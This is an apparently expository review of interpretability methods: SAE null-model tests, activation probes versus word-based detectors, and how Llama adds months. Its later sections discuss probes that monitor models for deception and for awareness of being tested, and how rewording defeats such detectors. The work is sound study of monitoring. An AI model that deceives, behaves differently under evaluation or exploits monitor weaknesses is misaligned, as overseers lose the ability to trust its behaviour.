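The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes nonzero z values, which pushes most of them to zero. Some newer designs drop the penalty. TopK, for example, instead keeps only the k strongest features for each activation.

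This objective does not measure whether the parts are meaningful. Researchers hope that the parts that best reconstruct activations, when only a few can be used at a time, are the ones the model itself uses. They usually measure reconstruction by explained variance, which is R² applied to whole activations.

Each feature therefore has two sets of weights. Its row in the encoder determines when it is active, and its direction in the decoder determines what it adds to the activation. Some tests of SAEs depend on only one of these sets.

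### How a language model labels the features

An SAE has far too many features for people to label, so an LLM usually does it. The LLM is given snippets of text in which a feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description such as "words for family members". The research group EleutherAI estimated that its open-source pipeline could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

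A second prompt then tests the label. In the original method, called simulation, an LLM given only the label predicts how active the feature will be on each token of new text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Detection takes less compute because the LLM only has to pick out the snippets in which the feature is active.

Fuzzing also checks whether the label picks out the right tokens. The LLM is given snippets with some tokens marked, and the feature was active on the marked tokens in only some of the snippets. With the label "words for family members", a mark on *brother* in "Her brother sold the car" looks right, and a mark on *sold* looks wrong. The score can be reported as an AUC.

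A high score means that the label accurately describes when the feature is active. A feature that is active only on the word *file* can get an excellent score with the label "the word *file*", although a search function could find the same occurrences.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. The paper's first title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title locates the problem in the scores rather than in SAEs.

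The study compared five versions of each model: the trained model, three randomized versions and a noise control. Two of the randomized versions had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained word vectors, like the hybrids used in early probing studies. The third used Pythia's weights from before training. The noise control kept the trained layers but replaced every input vector with fresh noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred.

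For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. The table summarizes the label scores in the largest model and the results for a measure called token entropy.

| Version | Input vectors | Layers | Label scores | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High | Rises with depth |
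| Re-randomized, word vectors kept | Trained | Random | Similar to trained | Mostly low |
| Fully re-randomized | Random | Random | Similar to trained | Mostly low |
| Before training | Random | Random | Similar to trained | Mostly low |
| Noise control | New noise for every token | Trained | Near chance | High |

Detection scores and measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations showed a similar pattern. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million didn't change the results much. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained versions, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

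An average label score therefore can't show that the features come from anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. They expected simple features in the random networks and more abstract ones in the trained network, and they looked for a metric that would measure this difference.

Token entropy is that number. Take the snippets in which a feature is most active, and let p_t be the share of its total activity that falls on token t. The entropy is

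H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t.

A feature active only on *file* has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features depend less on a single word. Entropy stayed lower in the randomized models because most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

The noise control shows that entropy alone doesn't measure abstractness. Its features had high entropy because they were active on unrelated tokens, and nobody could label them. High entropy can indicate abstractness only in features that also have accurate labels.

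Entropy can also miss features that depend on context. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word *the*, each in a different kind of text. One is active on *the* in mathematical writing and makes the model more likely to continue with *denominator* or *theorem*. A feature active only on *the* in one kind of text would have zero entropy, even though computing it requires context. It would be more direct to measure how much of a feature's activity the current token alone predicts.

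### Why random networks have readable features

Text is already sparse before any network processes it. Each position holds one token out of about 50,000, and most words and topics are absent from most texts. A random layer scrambles this structure but doesn't destroy it. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of strengths that are nearly all zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

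Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so the output is a sum of as few parts as the input. An SAE can still be trained on the output to find those parts. Real layers also have nonlinearities, but in a small example Heap and colleagues found that this sparse structure also survived a random network with ReLUs.

Transformers preserve token identity particularly well because each layer adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Token identity is also the easiest thing for a labelling LLM to describe. Heap and colleagues gave each SAE 64 times as many features as the activations have entries. Pythia-6.9B therefore got 262,144 features, or about five for every token in the vocabulary, while the 70-million-parameter model got 32,768, which is fewer than one per token. This difference may partly explain why the random networks' features were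 harder to label in the small models.

Random layers may also create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, the output was nearly as easy to rebuild from a few features as the output for sparse inputs. They also trained SAEs on GloVe vectors and found the vectors only somewhat easier to rebuild than noise with the same mean and variance. The vectors became easier to rebuild after passing through the random network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or created structure matters more in random transformers.

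SAE researchers quickly replied that single-token features explained the result. In the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update...*, one noted that all three sample features from the random network in the original paper's appendix were single-token features. Another reply quoted Leo Gao, who had helped build SAEs for GPT-4. Gao blamed the evaluation method and was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse than those from real LLMs. The entropy results support this explanation. But accepting it means conceding the main point, since researchers had been using these same label scores as evidence that their SAEs worked.

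### Where trained networks do better

Bricken and colleagues had already used this kind of control, training an SAE on a one-layer transformer after shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. Many of the resulting features were active on a single token, such as *span*, *file* or *nature*. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable material such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone has. They based this conclusion on reading the features, but Heap and colleagues note that label scores also separated trained from random one-layer models.

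Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are sparse in the input, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be. Another difference is that the position of the pieces depends on all the moves so far, so no single token contains it and features that only identify tokens are of little use.

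Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison on language in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs. Prompted by Heap and colleagues' result, they trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once with its final weights and once with its weights before training.

Label scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. This comparison used detection instead of fuzzing, which Karvonen and colleagues think may explain some of the difference from the earlier result. It can't explain all of it, because Heap and colleagues had found similar detection scores too. The SAE's smaller size may also matter, since 16,000 features are too few for each of the 50,000 tokens to have its own.

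The trained model did much better on sparse probing, which picks the one or few features most associated with a concept, such as the language of a text or a person's profession, and trains a classifier only on those. Part of this advantage comes from the activations rather than the SAE. A probe on the full activations, without any SAE, was right 94% of the time for the trained model and 84% for the random one. The test averages activations over a whole text before probing, so the probe on a random network receives roughly a scrambled count of how often each word appears. That is apparently enough to reach 84%, and training adds the other 10 points.

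Two further tests gave opposite results. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two things, for instance gender and profession, because every nurse in its training data was a woman and every professor a man. It then deletes the gender features and checks whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart. The trained model scored clearly higher on this test. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features for one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. The random model scored higher on this test, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to its classifiers starting from a lower accuracy.

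Neither result should count for much. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited these tests, partly by running them on artificial activations whose true features are known. With the tests' standard settings, targeted probe perturbation scores had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE recovered the true features, and spurious correlation removal gave an SAE built from the true features a lower score than 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs. On a real LLM, both scores could fall as an SAE trained.

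Sparse probing did much better in the audit. Its scores had a rank correlation with true recovery of between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the SAE was large enough to learn, depending on the task and the number of features used. It is therefore the best evidence in SAEBench that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

### Freezing part of the SAE

In all these comparisons, the SAE trained normally and the network under study varied. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the LLM as it was and froze parts of the SAE at random values. Their null model therefore tests the SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues tested the network it is applied to. If a partly random SAE scores as well as a normal one, the score can't show that the SAE found the right features, even if the LLM has a lot of learned structure.

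They used three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

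The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from observing an SAE during training. After 5% of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions had hardly moved.

Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines nearly matched normal SAEs, scoring 0.87 versus 0.90 on labels, 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores, since the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. The table gives results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at a time.

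| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across two LLMs and two SAE designs, the normal SAE explained significantly more variance than a baseline in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at one-feature probing in 21 of them and at causal editing in 20. These tests used only three training runs per SAE, so there may be small differences in the comparisons that weren't significant.

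### What each frozen part can test

Label scores and sparse probing depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so its good scores on these two tests don't come from random features. An SAE with a frozen encoder is the proper null model for these tests, and it does clearly worse. Only about 30% of its features had a label score above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5, while normal SAEs averaged 0.90.

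The frozen-decoder result is still surprising, since that encoder is trained only to reconstruct activations from random directions. It also means that a good label is almost no evidence that the feature's direction is right. This matters for steering, which depends on the direction.

One-feature probing is also weak because it uses the best of 73,728 features, and some of them will be associated with almost any concept by accident. Korznikov and colleagues believe this inflates the scores of all SAEs, and it would explain how a frozen encoder reaches 0.64 when guessing gives 0.50. Accidental matches should help less when a concept needs several features that complement each other, and the gap between the normal SAE and the frozen encoder does grow from 0.08 with one feature to 0.12 with five.

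Causal editing also tests the directions. The researcher gives the LLM a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the feature values for *Paris* with those for *Tokyo*. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5.

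Compared with that floor, the frozen decoder's 0.55 shows almost no effect, while the normal SAE's 0.72 shows a real one. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, the normal SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and most baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. Those near ties show only that editing hardly worked with any of the methods.

The soft-frozen decoder is the one baseline that really matches normal SAEs at editing, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction can match a given true feature exactly only if its random starting point has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of this being true for any of the directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A direction doesn't need to match a feature exactly to be useful, though. Let r be its random starting point and f a true feature perpendicular to r, both of length 1. The direction

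d = 0.8r + 0.6f

satisfies the constraint, and its cosine similarity with the true feature is 0.6. Since the random parts of different features are unrelated, they may partly cancel when many features are active together.

Their results suggest that this freedom matters. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lets each direction turn by at most 18°, explained variance was still 0.69 and the editing score 0.68. With frozen directions drawn in the same way, the scores were 0.43 and 0.56. Letting the directions turn by up to 18° therefore removed nearly half the error left by the frozen ones and produced most of the ability to edit. The soft-frozen SAE shows that an SAE can do well without finding the exact features, but this doesn't mean it can do well without learning.

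### When the true features are known

Nobody knows the true features of real LLMs, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and the same number active at once as in the artificial data. They counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

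In one version, all features were equally common. Three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

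An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. TopK did well when features were equally common, so the failure isn't universal, but that success didn't carry over to real activations. On Gemma, frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

The artificial data may also be unusually hard. Chanin tested SAEs with 4,096 features on a different artificial dataset with 16,384 features, some of which belong to hierarchies. The average cosine similarity between SAE directions and their matched true features was between 0.56 and 0.79, which is far from perfect but much better than finding 3 in 3,200. On the same benchmark, Korznikov and colleagues again found that TopK recovered features best.

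Chanin cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers train the same SAE again on the same model with a different random seed. If many sets of features reconstruct the activations about equally well, a particular feature may exist because of the seed, even if its label is accurate.

Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs on two one-layer transformers trained on the same text from different seeds. A typical feature in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. This makes it unlikely that the features are accidents of one training run. However, it doesn't show that they reflect what the models learned, because features that merely reflect the shared training text would agree as well.

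### Which measures could pass both tests?

No measure in these studies clearly separates normal SAEs on trained LLMs from both null models. Explained variance separates normal from frozen SAEs every time but was similar for trained and random LLMs. Token entropy separates trained from random LLMs, but Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure it on frozen SAEs. Sparse probing comes closest, although normal SAEs have only a small lead over the frozen baselines when the probe uses one feature.

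A more thorough version of sparse probing may do better. SAEBench's original test uses five datasets, while sae-probes, which was added later, uses 113. In Chanin's audit, sae-probes was the most reliable test of overall quality. Its score changed by only about 0.2% when the test was repeated with a new random seed. It distinguished quite different SAE designs throughout training, but did not reliably separate variants of the same design. The audit compared trained SAEs on a trained LLM, so how random LLMs or frozen SAEs would score on sae-probes is an open question.

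*Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions* adapts the local learning coefficient (LLC) to single directions. The LLC measures, roughly, how complex a trained network is, based on how quickly its performance worsens as its weights change. The post reports that the adapted measure separates SAE features from random directions. The project was exploratory, and one of its authors wrote that they hadn't known in advance which of the two should score lower, so it is hard to say what the difference means.

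Researchers can also test how a feature affects the model's output. An SAE is trained only on activations, without information about how later parts of the network use them. Bricken and colleagues therefore argue that if a feature's effects on the output make sense, that must be a property of the model. When they deleted the DNA feature, the model got worse at predicting the rest of a DNA sequence. When they held a feature at a high value, the model produced text that fitted the feature's interpretation.

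They also turned this into a score. An LLM wrote a label for each feature from the texts where the feature was active, then used the label to judge whether the feature makes a given next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike fuzzing, this test depends on the feature's direction. A frozen random direction should promote an arbitrary set of tokens, so an SAE with a frozen decoder should fail this test even though its labels look fine. The same should be true of a network with random weights, whose output has no sensible relation to its input. The published result comes from a one-layer model, where a feature acts almost directly on the output. In a deep LLM, later layers can transform a feature's effect before it reaches the output, so the test would need to trace the effect through those layers.

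## Do detectors built on a model's activations beat detectors built on words?

Developers can also run probes and SAE features as detectors while an LLM is in use, to flag deceptive replies, harmful requests or signs that the model recognizes it is being tested. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes often catch problems earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read the text.

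Activation probes add little computation because the LLM computes the activations anyway. The best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for an LLM with 8 billion parameters reading the same text. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so it is only worth using if it finds something that a text classifier would miss or would need much more computation to find.

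If a detector based on word counts matches a probe on a model's activations, the probe's score can be achieved without contextual computation. An LLM that reads the transcript uses context, so a probe that only matches the LLM may still be picking up much more than words. Comparing the probe with an LLM is mainly useful for choosing a monitor.

### A giveaway word

Suppose someone collects 20 replies from a sales chatbot, 10 false and 10 true. The word *honestly* occurs in nine of the false replies and one of the true ones. A detector that flags every reply containing *honestly* as false gets 18 of the 20 right.

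Suppose two probes also get 18 right. One uses a direction in the activations that tracks the word *honestly*. The other uses a direction that tracks whether the reply contradicts the product description, and its two mistakes are on difficult replies. Rewording the replies so that *honestly* appears in five false and five true ones, without changing their claims, will separate the two probes, whereas collecting more replies from the same chatbot won't.

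| Detector | Correct on the original replies | Correct on the reworded replies |
|---|---|---|
| Word counter | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Probe that registers *honestly* | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Probe that registers contradictions | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

A probe that ties with a word-based detector on the original replies may therefore still use more than words, but its score is no evidence that it does. Real probes can use both words and other cues, in which case rewording the replies lowers their scores by less than if they relied on words alone.

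### Concept detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tests how well different methods detect 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain each concept. Every concept has 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. Some of the test texts use a related word in a different sense, which should mislead a detector that only counts words. The table gives the average AUC.

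| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| LLM that reads the text | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the training texts | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
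| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

(The bag of words has no layers, but its score varies because each layer has its own set of concepts.)

On average, the difference of means on activations puts 5.8% of pairs in the wrong order, about a third fewer than the bag of words, which gets 8.6% wrong. SAE features chosen by their labels do far worse than the bag of words. The labels seem to be much of the problem, since SAE features chosen using the training texts do as well as the bag of words.

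These scores probably overstate how well most of the methods detect concepts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts containing the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary texts without it, so a detector could score well just by recognizing which model wrote a text. Wu and colleagues say their bag-of-words detector exploits statistical biases in LLM-written text, and a probe could exploit them too.

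Directions that were good for detection also weren't necessarily good for steering. When Wu and colleagues steered with the same directions, the linear probe scored 0.10 out of 2 and the difference of means scored 0.24, while prompting the model scored 0.89. SAEs scored 0.17, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that result.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding probes on SAE features helps a researcher who already has five ordinary kinds of probe. Across 113 classification datasets, adding them made results slightly worse on average. All the probes used activations, so the study doesn't compare activations with words, but two of its examples show how a feature can depend on wording.

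In one dataset, a single SAE feature separated human texts from ChatGPT texts with an AUC of 0.82, although it responds mainly to punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. Another feature recognized the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French.

### Tests that words can pass

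Word counts can work well for detecting categories with a distinctive vocabulary. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that counts words and word pairs reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic comments and on attempts to get around a model's safety rules. A probe on the model's activations did somewhat better on toxicity, at 0.95 against 0.90. The gap was larger for sentiment, at 0.97 against 0.83, plausibly because negation and sarcasm can reverse what individual words suggest.

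Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting every probe score relative to a floor, the score that simple features of the text can reach. If a perfect score is 1, the probe's share of the remaining room is

(probe score − floor) / (1 − floor).

Garg applied this to Gurnee and Tegmark's place names, using counts of two- to four-letter strings as the text features. On world places, the text features reached an R² of 0.61 and Llama-2-70B reached 0.91, which is 77% of the way from the text features' score to a perfect score. On places in New York City, the text features reached 0.33 and Llama reached 0.36, which is only 4% of the way, and the difference is within the margin of error.

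The text-only baseline was much higher for probes published in 2024 that infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, and a text classifier was 92% to 98% accurate. However, LLMs had role-played the users and written the conversations to reveal these attributes. Garg points out that the result leaves open whether the model represents the attributes.

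Sometimes a flaw in the test set lets a detector built on words score well. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examined benchmarks in which a detector must judge whether a conversation breaks a given rule. On one of them, DynaBench, a bag-of-words classifier that wasn't given the rule reached an AUC of 0.98 when trained and tested on different parts of the test set. It scored close to chance when trained on the benchmark's official training data, so the words that reveal the answer are specific to the test set. The paper concludes that four of seven public compliance benchmarks can't be used to determine whether a probe detects anything beyond words.

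### What happens when the wording changes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes that detect harmful requests in seven LLMs with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On requests from the same datasets as the training examples, the probes were over 98% accurate, and a simple classifier based on word counts was mostly over 95% accurate.

The probes did badly on two new collections of harmful prompts, catching between 0% and 43% of the requests. A threshold set too high can't fully explain this, because one probe flagged 10% of a set of harmless instructions but none of the requests in one harmful collection. Wang and colleagues didn't test the word counter on the new datasets, so their results don't show whether the probes generalize any better than it does.

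GPT-4o replaced the harmful content in some of the requests but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. After GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17%. They had evidently learned the phrasing of harmful requests in the training data as well as their content.

When asked directly whether a request was harmful, however, three of the LLMs were right at least 96% of the time on all four datasets tested. A probe may therefore fail on new wording because its training examples allowed an easier solution, rather than because the model lacks the concept.

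Activations have a clearer advantage in *Structured but Silent* (2026), where the task is to predict what capabilities an LLM needs to answer a query. On the main test, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached 94% accuracy and the best text classifier reached 86%. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probe fell to 60% and the best text classifier to 39%, widening the gap from 8 points to 22.

### Truth and its opposites

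Garg's strongest evidence for activations comes from probes for truth. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained such probes on one set of true and false statements and tested them on another. Garg trained text classifiers on the same statements, using counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The table gives accuracy, and guessing scores about 0.50.

| Training statements | Test statements | Text classifier | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
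|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their countries, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the words that mark a true statement about numbers or cities don't help the text classifier judge statements about Spanish vocabulary. The probes still classify nearly all of these statements correctly. The contradiction probe would give the same result in the chatbot example.

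In the last row, the training data allow a shortcut. A low number after *than* usually makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. A text classifier that learns the "larger than" pattern gets every test statement wrong. The 13B probe was wrong 93% of the time, so it had probably learned something similar, such as whether the first number is larger. When the training set included both kinds of statement, the shortcut no longer worked, and the probe learned a direction that also worked in Spanish.

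### Awareness of being tested

Researchers use the same method to look for signs that a model recognizes a test, usually by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. Benchmark questions also differ from user prompts in format, since many are multiple choice. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its format on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained the standard probe on only the first and third groups in the table, and the paired probe on all four.

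| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe: "test" | Paired probe: "test" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Exam | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as exam questions | Ordinary use | Exam | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detects exam format. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone had almost no effect, so formality isn't the cue.

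Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise describes it as recovering a genuine signal of context. This may be too generous, because the opening line of a dialogue usually doesn't show that it comes from a benchmark. A probe that labels all of these lines correctly has probably learned to recognize the dataset. The user prompts had been rewritten by another LLM, DeepSeek-V3, whose style may also give them away. Training a word counter on the same four groups would be an easy check. The results do support Devbunova's main claim that standard probes can't isolate awareness of a test.

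### Deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tested the best-known deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B in situations such as concealing insider trading, and reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. But the ordinary chats had nothing to do with deception, so a detector that responds to any talk of deception would also rarely flag them.

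Later tests suggest that this is part of what the probe does. *Position* (2026) tested it on honest texts that look deceptive, such as an actor rehearsing a lie or a translation of one, and found that it often flagged them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, mentions in a summary in its *All Science Papers* that the probe also fires when a model honestly confesses to an earlier deception.

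The same summary compares the probe with GPT-4o, which read the transcript and judged whether Llama had been deceptive. The two did about equally well, although the researchers had put more work into improving the probe. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection project, is more favourable to reading the text. A small LLM judge worked well on most forms of deception, partly because it could use its own knowledge and the earlier conversation. Probes worked fairly well within a single scenario but poorly outside their training data.

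Classifiers based on word counts can also look like lie detectors. In *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), LLMs played Werewolf, a party game in which a few players hide that they are werewolves. The classifiers could separate the roles, but they were at least as good at telling ordinary villagers from villagers with special powers, both of whom are on the honest side. The paper therefore doesn't present them as deception detectors. It would be useful to test probes the same way, on two groups that differ in role but not in honesty.

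As another safeguard, *Telling FIBS* (2026) scores each transcript twice with a probe, once with "Yes." and once with "No." filled in as the model's answer to a follow-up question, and subtracts one score from the other. If a detector only adds up fixed word scores, the transcript's contribution cancels out and the difference is the same for every transcript. Any variation in the difference must come from how the model combines the answer with the text before it.

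### Is a detector that relies on words good enough?

Recognizing words is enough for some purposes. If toxic comments keep using the same slurs, a detector that recognizes slurs will keep working, whether or not it has any concept of toxicity. But its test score is a poor guide to how well it will do once the wording changes. Garg's text classifiers for user attributes were 92% to 98% accurate on conversations like those they had trained on. When they were trained on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones from Llama-2-Chat, their accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

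McKenzie and colleagues built a probe to detect high-stakes conversations, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They trained it on texts written by GPT-4o, after removing those that a bag-of-words classifier could label from a few telltale words, and tested it on six datasets from other sources. The probe's average AUC was 0.92, and a bag-of-words classifier did far worse. The filtering put that classifier at a disadvantage by removing the training texts that suited it best, but the result still shows that a probe can learn the concept from examples without such telltale words.

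The probe did about as well as medium-sized LLMs that read the text, though the largest ones were better. With false alarms limited to 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best LLM monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to an LLM. The combination often beat either detector alone, even when the LLM was the weaker of the two, so the two must make different mistakes. Adding the LLM would help little if both relied on the same words.

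A probe should add the most on texts that another detector has misclassified because of their wording. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested this on unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, a probe on the classifier's activations caught 29% to 81% of these items, while a detector using word and letter counts caught 7% to 56%. The probe caught at least 21 percentage points more in every combination, although the text features had less tuning.

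## Can a structure that a shallow model shares still be part of a computation?

Word2vec has a circle of months and a rough map of the world. This shows that word associations can produce such structures, but it doesn't rule out that an LLM uses them. Word2vec has no later layers that could use its circle, whereas an LLM passes its activations through many more layers, any of which could depend on the circle.

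Suppose two LLMs have both learned from word associations to place the months on a circle at layer 10. Later layers in one model rotate the circle to answer questions about dates, while later layers in the other don't use it. A probe at layer 10 gets the same score on both models, and comparing them with word2vec doesn't distinguish them either. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the circle and see whether the answers change.

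In the comments under jacob_drori's post about the globe in Llama 3, one commenter objected that simple word statistics would give a similar map. The writer Gwern replied that people had been getting this kind of knowledge out of word embeddings from the start, and called the dispute "a modus ponens/tollens thing". Both sides accept that if the LLM's map is a world model, then so is word2vec's. One side concludes that the LLM has no world model because it thinks word2vec obviously has none, but the other could equally conclude that word2vec has a modest one. The tie between the two models can't settle which conclusion is right, and neither conclusion establishes what the LLM does with its map.

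At least one structure from word2vec seems to have a counterpart that an LLM uses. Feucht and colleagues describe a 2023 study of GPT-2 Medium by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in which later feedforward layers output a "get the capital" vector. Adding this vector to the activation for *Poland* makes the model output *Warsaw*. Feucht and colleagues suspect that this vector may be the same one they get by subtracting *Greece* from *Athens*.

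### How Llama adds six months to August

A circle would be a convenient way to calculate with months. If January is at 0° and each later month is 30° further round, August is at 210°. Six months after August is half a turn further, at 210° + 180° = 390°, which is the same angle as 30°, the position of February. Small transformers trained only on modular addition do calculate with periodic components of this kind.

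*Arithmetic in the Wild* tested whether Llama-3.1-8B does the same. The model answers 82% of questions like "what month is six months after August?" correctly when the interval is at most a year. The study used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the activations that carry one quantity, such as the answer. It copies only that part of the activation from one prompt into another:

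h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o).

Here h_o is the activation in the prompt being edited, h_c is the activation in the other prompt, and the columns of R are the directions. Training adjusts R until the model gives the answer the swap should produce on the edited prompt.

Llama combines the month and the interval at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Probes found the circle at the month's own token in every layer, but didn't find it reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25. To see what layer 18 contained instead, the researchers copied its result for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt. Llama then tended to output 14, and the swap never made it more likely to name a month. Results of 9 and 21 also stayed distinct, although both correspond to September. The swaps gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where the output was too high by exactly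 100. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made Llama answer "February".

To find the month six months after August, Llama computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. It doesn't seem to use the circle of months for the addition, but it does use periodic features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the same periods produce peaks in raw counts of numbers.

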